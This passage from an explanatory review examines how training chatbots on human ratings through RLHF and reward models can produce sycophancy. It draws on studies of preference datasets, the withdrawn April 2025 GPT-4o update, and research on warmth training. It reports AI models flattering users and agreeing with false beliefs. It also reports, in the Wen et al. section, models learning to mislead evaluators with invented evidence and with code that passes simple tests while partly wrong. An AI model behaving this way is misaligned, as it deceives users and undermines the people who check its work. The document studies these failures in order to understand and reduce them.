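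Sun and Wang's experiment raises the more basic problem that agreeableness may not form a single scale. In their results, moving towards the user's opinion raised or lowered authenticity depending on the chatbot's manner. The mixed associations on the Social Sycophancy Scale suggest something similar. If a developer made a chatbot more enthusiastic, which people like, and then added flattery, which they don't, ratings would rise and then fall, but the peak would only mark the switch from one to the other. Researchers could avoid this by varying agreement over several levels while holding manner and facts constant, and then doing the same with praise.

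Differences between people could also create a peak in the average ratings that doesn't appear in any individual's ratings. For example, two equal-sized groups might rate three increasingly agreeable chatbots. The first group likes some agreement and doesn't mind more, so it rates them 3, 4 and 4. The second doesn't need agreement and dislikes a lot of it, so it rates them 4, 4 and 3. The averages are 3.5, 4 and 3.5, which rise and then fall even though neither group's ratings do. To tell this apart from a real peak, researchers would need each person to rate every version. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants tried both of their chatbots, but two versions are too few to show a peak in the middle.

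## What happens when ratings are used to train chatbots

Developers use people's ratings to train chatbots as well as to compare them. When raters prefer agreeable answers, this training can make the chatbot more likely to agree with other users, even when they are wrong. The size of the effect depends on what the raters reward and how strongly the developer trains the chatbot to earn high ratings.

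### From a choice to a habit

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It begins with a model that can already write answers.

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same question, and a person chooses the best one. Many such choices make up the preference data.
2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model (or preference model), to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score.
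3. The chatbot answers new questions and the reward model scores the answers. The training software then adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

Developers need the reward model because it would cost too much to have people judge every answer in the third step. It commonly turns scores into predicted choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, which Miroyan and colleagues also used to rank chatbots:

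P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose that when a user states a false belief, raters prefer a reply that agrees over one that corrects the user 55% of the time (an invented figure). A reward model that predicts this rate exactly must score the agreeing reply about 0.20 points higher, because 1 / (1 + e^−0.20) ≈ 0.55. Training the chatbot to maximize this score then favors agreeing with the false belief over correcting it.

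The third step can enlarge the mistake. With nothing to restrain it, the chatbot would learn to give the higher-scoring reply every time, however small its lead. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour, and β stands for the strength of that penalty. In theory, training then ends here:

odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × e^(score advantage of agreeing / β)

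The table applies this to a chatbot that agreed with false beliefs 10% of the time before training.

| Raters choose the agreeing reply | Chatbot agrees after training, β = 0.1 | Chatbot agrees after training, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the time | 45% | 86% |
| 50% of the time | 10% | 10% |
| 45% of the time | 1.5% | 0.2% |

If raters prefer agreeable answers by five percentage points, training on their ratings can make the chatbot agree with most false beliefs. An equally small preference for corrections would nearly eliminate this agreement, so training on ratings does not have to produce sycophancy. The formula simplifies real training, partly because it leaves out the reward model's mistakes.

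*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes whether an answer is correct, whether people judge it correct, and whether the reward model scores it highly. If a chatbot learns to give bad answers that only the reward model scores highly, people will notice them and can reject them. If the answers also convince people, approval rises and nobody has an obvious reason to intervene. For example, raters tend to miss errors in assertive answers, and a reward model trained on their ratings could have the same weakness.

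### What people's choices reward

Sharma and colleagues looked for a lean towards agreement in HH-RLHF, a dataset of choices that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, collected from crowdworkers. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression to the crowdworkers' choices:

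log-odds that answer A wins = α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if answer B has more and 0 if they don't differ. Each α is the weight that best explains the choices. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices that weren't used to fit it, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was one of the strongest predictors of which answer raters preferred, though not always the strongest when they varied the analysis. Raters also preferred truthful answers more often, all else equal. No feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about six percentage points, so raters would choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs over an otherwise similar one at most about 56 times in 100.

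This does not show that crowdworkers rewarded sycophancy, because the users' beliefs may have been correct. The regression included truthfulness, which should have separated agreement with correct beliefs from agreement with mistaken ones, but the truthfulness labels came from GPT-4. If GPT-4 missed an error in the losing answer, the regression could have attributed the other answer's win to agreement rather than truthfulness.

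Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, checked whether the agreement was warranted. They examined HH-RLHF and two other datasets. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users who compare two chatbots on their own questions, while Community Alignment has people in five countries choose among four answers. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, assessed whether the user's claims were valid and placed each answer on a scale from 0 (strongly challenges the user) to 6 (explicitly validates the user). The researchers then calculated a margin for each dataset:

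margin = share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable − share in which it was less agreeable

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The preference for agreeable answers looks smaller when the data include pairs whose answers were equally agreeable. When one answer was more agreeable, people chose it about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. These figures include cases where the user was right, so the next table separates some of the claims by type.

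| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement was for answers that agreed with valid claims, which accurate raters should prefer. The main exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters favored agreement by the widest margin on invalid claims about morals or relationships. These voters were judging answers to their own messages, and some may have resented criticism. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that they picked what they liked, whereas the Community Alignment task may have encouraged people to think more explicitly about values.

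For American participants in Community Alignment, the appendix gives a margin of +10.1 for invalid factual claims and only +3.4 for valid ones, so they seem to have favoured agreement more when the user was wrong. But the +10.1 comes from 375 comparisons. The margin of error would be about seven points if these were independent, and it should be larger because each chosen answer appears in several comparisons. The breakdowns give no matching figure for Chatbot Arena or HH-RLHF, where most conversations contained factual claims.

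The user's attitude also made a difference. When users made a valid claim but seemed defensive or wanted validation, the margins in favour of the more agreeable answer were +19.3 in HH-RLHF, +21.8 in Chatbot Arena and +8.6 in Community Alignment. When users made an invalid claim but seemed open to criticism, voters in Chatbot Arena slightly preferred the less agreeable answer (−3.5), while raters in the other two datasets still preferred the more agreeable one (+6.7 in HH-RLHF and +4.1 in Community Alignment).

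Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the evidence weakens the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter people. They also counted answers that agreed when they should have challenged the user. Preferred answers made this mistake more often than rejected ones, by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment.

These margins look negligible partly because most pairs were again ties. When only one of the two answers agreed inappropriately, people chose that answer about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. The first two figures are as large as the preference in the invented example above, where strong training produced a chatbot that agreed with 86% of false beliefs. The comparison is loose because the answers also differed in length, confidence and other ways that could have affected people's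 choices, but training could still turn a weak preference in the data into a strong effect on the chatbot.

Preferred answers were also less likely to challenge a user who deserved agreement, by 2.5 points in HH-RLHF, 4.1 in Chatbot Arena and 0.7 in Community Alignment. People therefore had a good reason to reject some of the less agreeable answers. But if people usually prefer agreeable answers because most users in the data are right, a reward model that cannot check the facts may learn to reward agreement even when the user is wrong.

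All these results depend on an AI grader. It matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 275 of 299 test answers. In all 24 mismatches, the grader flagged inappropriate agreement and the majority did not. AI grading was less reliable for judging which of two answers was more agreeable. When the researchers repeated the work with two other models, any two graders gave the same verdict on only 54% to 61% of pairs, although all three produced positive overall margins in every dataset. If a grader treats a popular misconception as true, it will also count agreement with that misconception as warranted.

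The researchers also have an interest in the outcome. Meta develops chatbots, and three of the team helped create Community Alignment, the dataset with the smallest margins. Sharma and colleagues worked at or with Anthropic, though they reported a weakness in the company's own data. Neither analysis involved training a chatbot on the human choices to see how agreeable it became.

### When the chatbot learns to score well

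Sharma and colleagues tested what happens when a reward model selects the answers. In best-of-N sampling, a chatbot writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger N gives the scores more influence over the output without changing the chatbot itself. They used the reward model from Claude 2's training and up to 32 answers.

More selection by the reward model made the answers follow the user's suggested answer less and repeat fewer of the user's mistakes about who had written a poem. The reward model therefore reduced some sycophancy, but it could have reduced more. The same model selected less sycophantic answers when its input included a user's request for truthful ones.

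During Claude 2's actual reinforcement learning, however, the model repeated more of users' mistakes about poems, and its feedback on an argument depended more on whether the user said they liked it. The model showed some sycophancy before this stage, so ratings were not the only cause. Earlier training on existing text and example answers probably contributed too.

A harder test used the misconceptions from the experiment in which crowdworkers sometimes chose a false reply over a correction. A model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 replies to each misconception. For the hardest misconceptions, the reply the reward model rated highest was sycophantic about 75% of the time. A judge that always preferred the truth would have chosen a sycophantic reply only about 25% of the time, when no truthful reply was available. In about half of these cases, then, the reward model rated a sycophantic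 reply above a truthful one.

Developers can also have an AI model do the rating, in which case the instructions given to the model replace people's preferences. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values that sound desirable, such as empathy and supportiveness, and had a model write grading instructions for each. None of the instructions mentioned sycophancy, but those for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

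They trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, with instructions that emphasised each value or its opposite. After 10 training steps, copies trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than those trained to emphasise the opposites. The gap grew to 1.07 points after 250 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000.

This is direct evidence that optimisation can enlarge a bias in the ratings, although the final rates were close, at 39.9% and 36.9%. A copy trained with neutral instructions reached 37.9%. The researchers had deliberately picked values likely to make an AI judge favour sycophancy. With 20 randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions.

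### More convincing without being more correct

Wen and colleagues tested whether a chatbot can learn to win people's approval without improving its answers. One model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice, while another wrote computer programs. People judged both models' work before and after the researchers trained them with reinforcement learning.

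For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They did not have enough human judgements of programs, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest of its tests. This reasonably imitated the human evaluators, who wrote only a few simple tests.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, and 10 university students with programming experience. They had three minutes to judge each question's answer or ten minutes to judge each program, and they earned more for correct judgments. They did not know whether an answer came from before or after the training.

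| Effect of reinforcement learning | Questions, specialised reward model | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the evaluators accepted | Up 6.0 points | Up 9.4 points | Up 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong answers the evaluators accepted | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | Up 18.3 points |

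The models' correctness barely improved. With the specialised reward model, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two options, worse than random guessing.

Greater leniency alone cannot explain this, because it would have made evaluators accept more correct answers too. If correctness did not change at all, the figures in the table give the change for wrong and correct answers:

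- extra wrong answers accepted = (rise in acceptance + rise in error rate) / 2
- extra correct answers accepted = (rise in acceptance − rise in error rate) / 2

After training, evaluators accepted about 14 more wrong programs in every 100, but no more correct ones. After training with the specialised reward model, they accepted about 11 more wrong answers and five fewer correct ones in every 100 answers to the questions. Training therefore made it harder for people to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

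Comments from the evaluators suggest that the question-answering model learned to select or invent evidence for wrong answers and to build consistent arguments with subtle flaws. They also suggest that the programming model learned to make fewer of the common mistakes that people look for, and to write programs that were harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests despite being partly wrong.

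The evaluators had not given an opinion for these models to agree with, so the experiment is evidence about persuasive errors rather than sycophancy. The models were also small, with about seven billion parameters, and are now far out of date. It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the experiment with newer ones. With a better reward signal, such as a full set of tests for each program, a model would gain less from wrong answers that look right.

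### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Feedback from ordinary users had helped to cause this behaviour. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described a combination of changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and updates involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the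 main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simple sum shows how this can happen. Suppose that the main signal scores a correction 0.6 points above an agreeing reply, while users' clicks score the agreeing reply 0.5 points higher (these numbers are invented). If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the correction wins overall:

0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.38

If its weight falls to 40%, the agreeing reply wins:

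0.4 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.06

The main signal still favours the correction as strongly as before, but the chatbot now learns to agree.

Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a specific test for it. The company released the update because users in the trial had liked the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

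The trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because it measured clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the update had been trained partly on clicks. If users reward unwarranted agreement, a model trained on their feedback will do well in a trial that measures the same feedback. The expert testers were more useful because they judged the behaviour by a different standard.

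OpenAI said it would test future models for sycophancy before release and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Feedback given later could be more informative if users have by then learned whether the advice was right. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, people's ratings followed correctness closely only after they had learned the truth. But many users never find out, and someone who believes a false answer may remain satisfied with it.

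The two accounts are credible partly because they are admissions of a mistake, but they contain little that outsiders can check. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish results showing how much each change contributed. The company wrote that users' clicks had "likely" amplified the shift and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that GPT-4o's rate of inappropriate agreement rose from about 28% to 46% when they put a short description of the user before a message designed to invite sycophancy. This effect could be relevant to memory, but the descriptions came from a public collection of imaginary users, so the increase in ordinary conversations may be smaller.

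### Does training for warmth cause errors?

Developers can also deliberately train a chatbot to be warm. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher retrained models on 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT, with ChatGPT's replies rewritten to sound warmer. The retrained models made more factual errors and were more sycophantic (*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, 2026).

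Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute the cause in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, arguing that retraining on long, casual conversations can make a model worse at short factual questions whatever the tone. To test this, they collected 15,870 conversations from the same kind of source and trained each of three small models separately on the original replies and on warm versions of them. The table shows the change in each model's score in percentage points, first for the original replies and then for the warm ones.

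| Test | Llama | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | −2, −6 | −5, −9 | −14, −5 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | −9, −9 | −9, −6 | −3, −2 |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | −2, −3 | −3, −4 | −10, −9 |
| MASK (honesty under pressure) | −16, −8 | +32, +34 | −26, −11 |

On the first three tests, scores fell by an average of 6.3 points after training on the original replies and 5.9 points after training on the warm ones. Retraining itself evidently caused most of the decline in this experiment, and warmth added nothing to it on average. Warmth may still have reduced scores on general knowledge, where the warm versions of Llama and Qwen each did four points worse than the versions trained on the original replies. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which might have increased the effect of retraining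 relative to that of tone.

In a second experiment, which used 4,803 training examples chosen to resemble the tests, warm models lost at most three points on general knowledge and two on common falsehoods. But their scores on MASK, an honesty test that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs, fell by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen and 13 for DeepSeek. For all three models, versions whose tone suited the task scored higher on honesty than the warm versions. With only 125 test items, some of these differences could be due to chance, but they are hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that warmth "is not the root cause".

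The second experiment did not include a version with a neutral tone. The tests therefore cannot show whether warmth itself reduced honesty or the alternative training improved it, for example by including firm replies to users seeking agreement. They also do not show whether neutral training on the same examples would have raised the factual scores.

The study provides weaker evidence about sycophancy than about facts. Before any retraining, the three models gave the non-sycophantic answer only 4% to 6% of the time on the sycophancy test, so they had almost no room to get worse. In a preliminary experiment, Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward another small model for empathy. The model became more empathetic, but its factual recall and honesty declined and it became slightly more sycophantic.

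Some of their other results suggest that warmth can reduce accuracy without retraining. When they instructed GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply, its score on TriviaQA fell from 73.2% to 62.0%. Unsuitable training data cannot explain that drop, though the automatic scoring may have rejected some correct answers because of their wording. A similar instruction had mixed effects on Llama, raising its score on maths problems from 39.0% to 64.6% but halving its score on medical reasoning. GPT-4o-mini got its best TriviaQA score when they instructed it to be warm on emotional matters and direct on factual ones.
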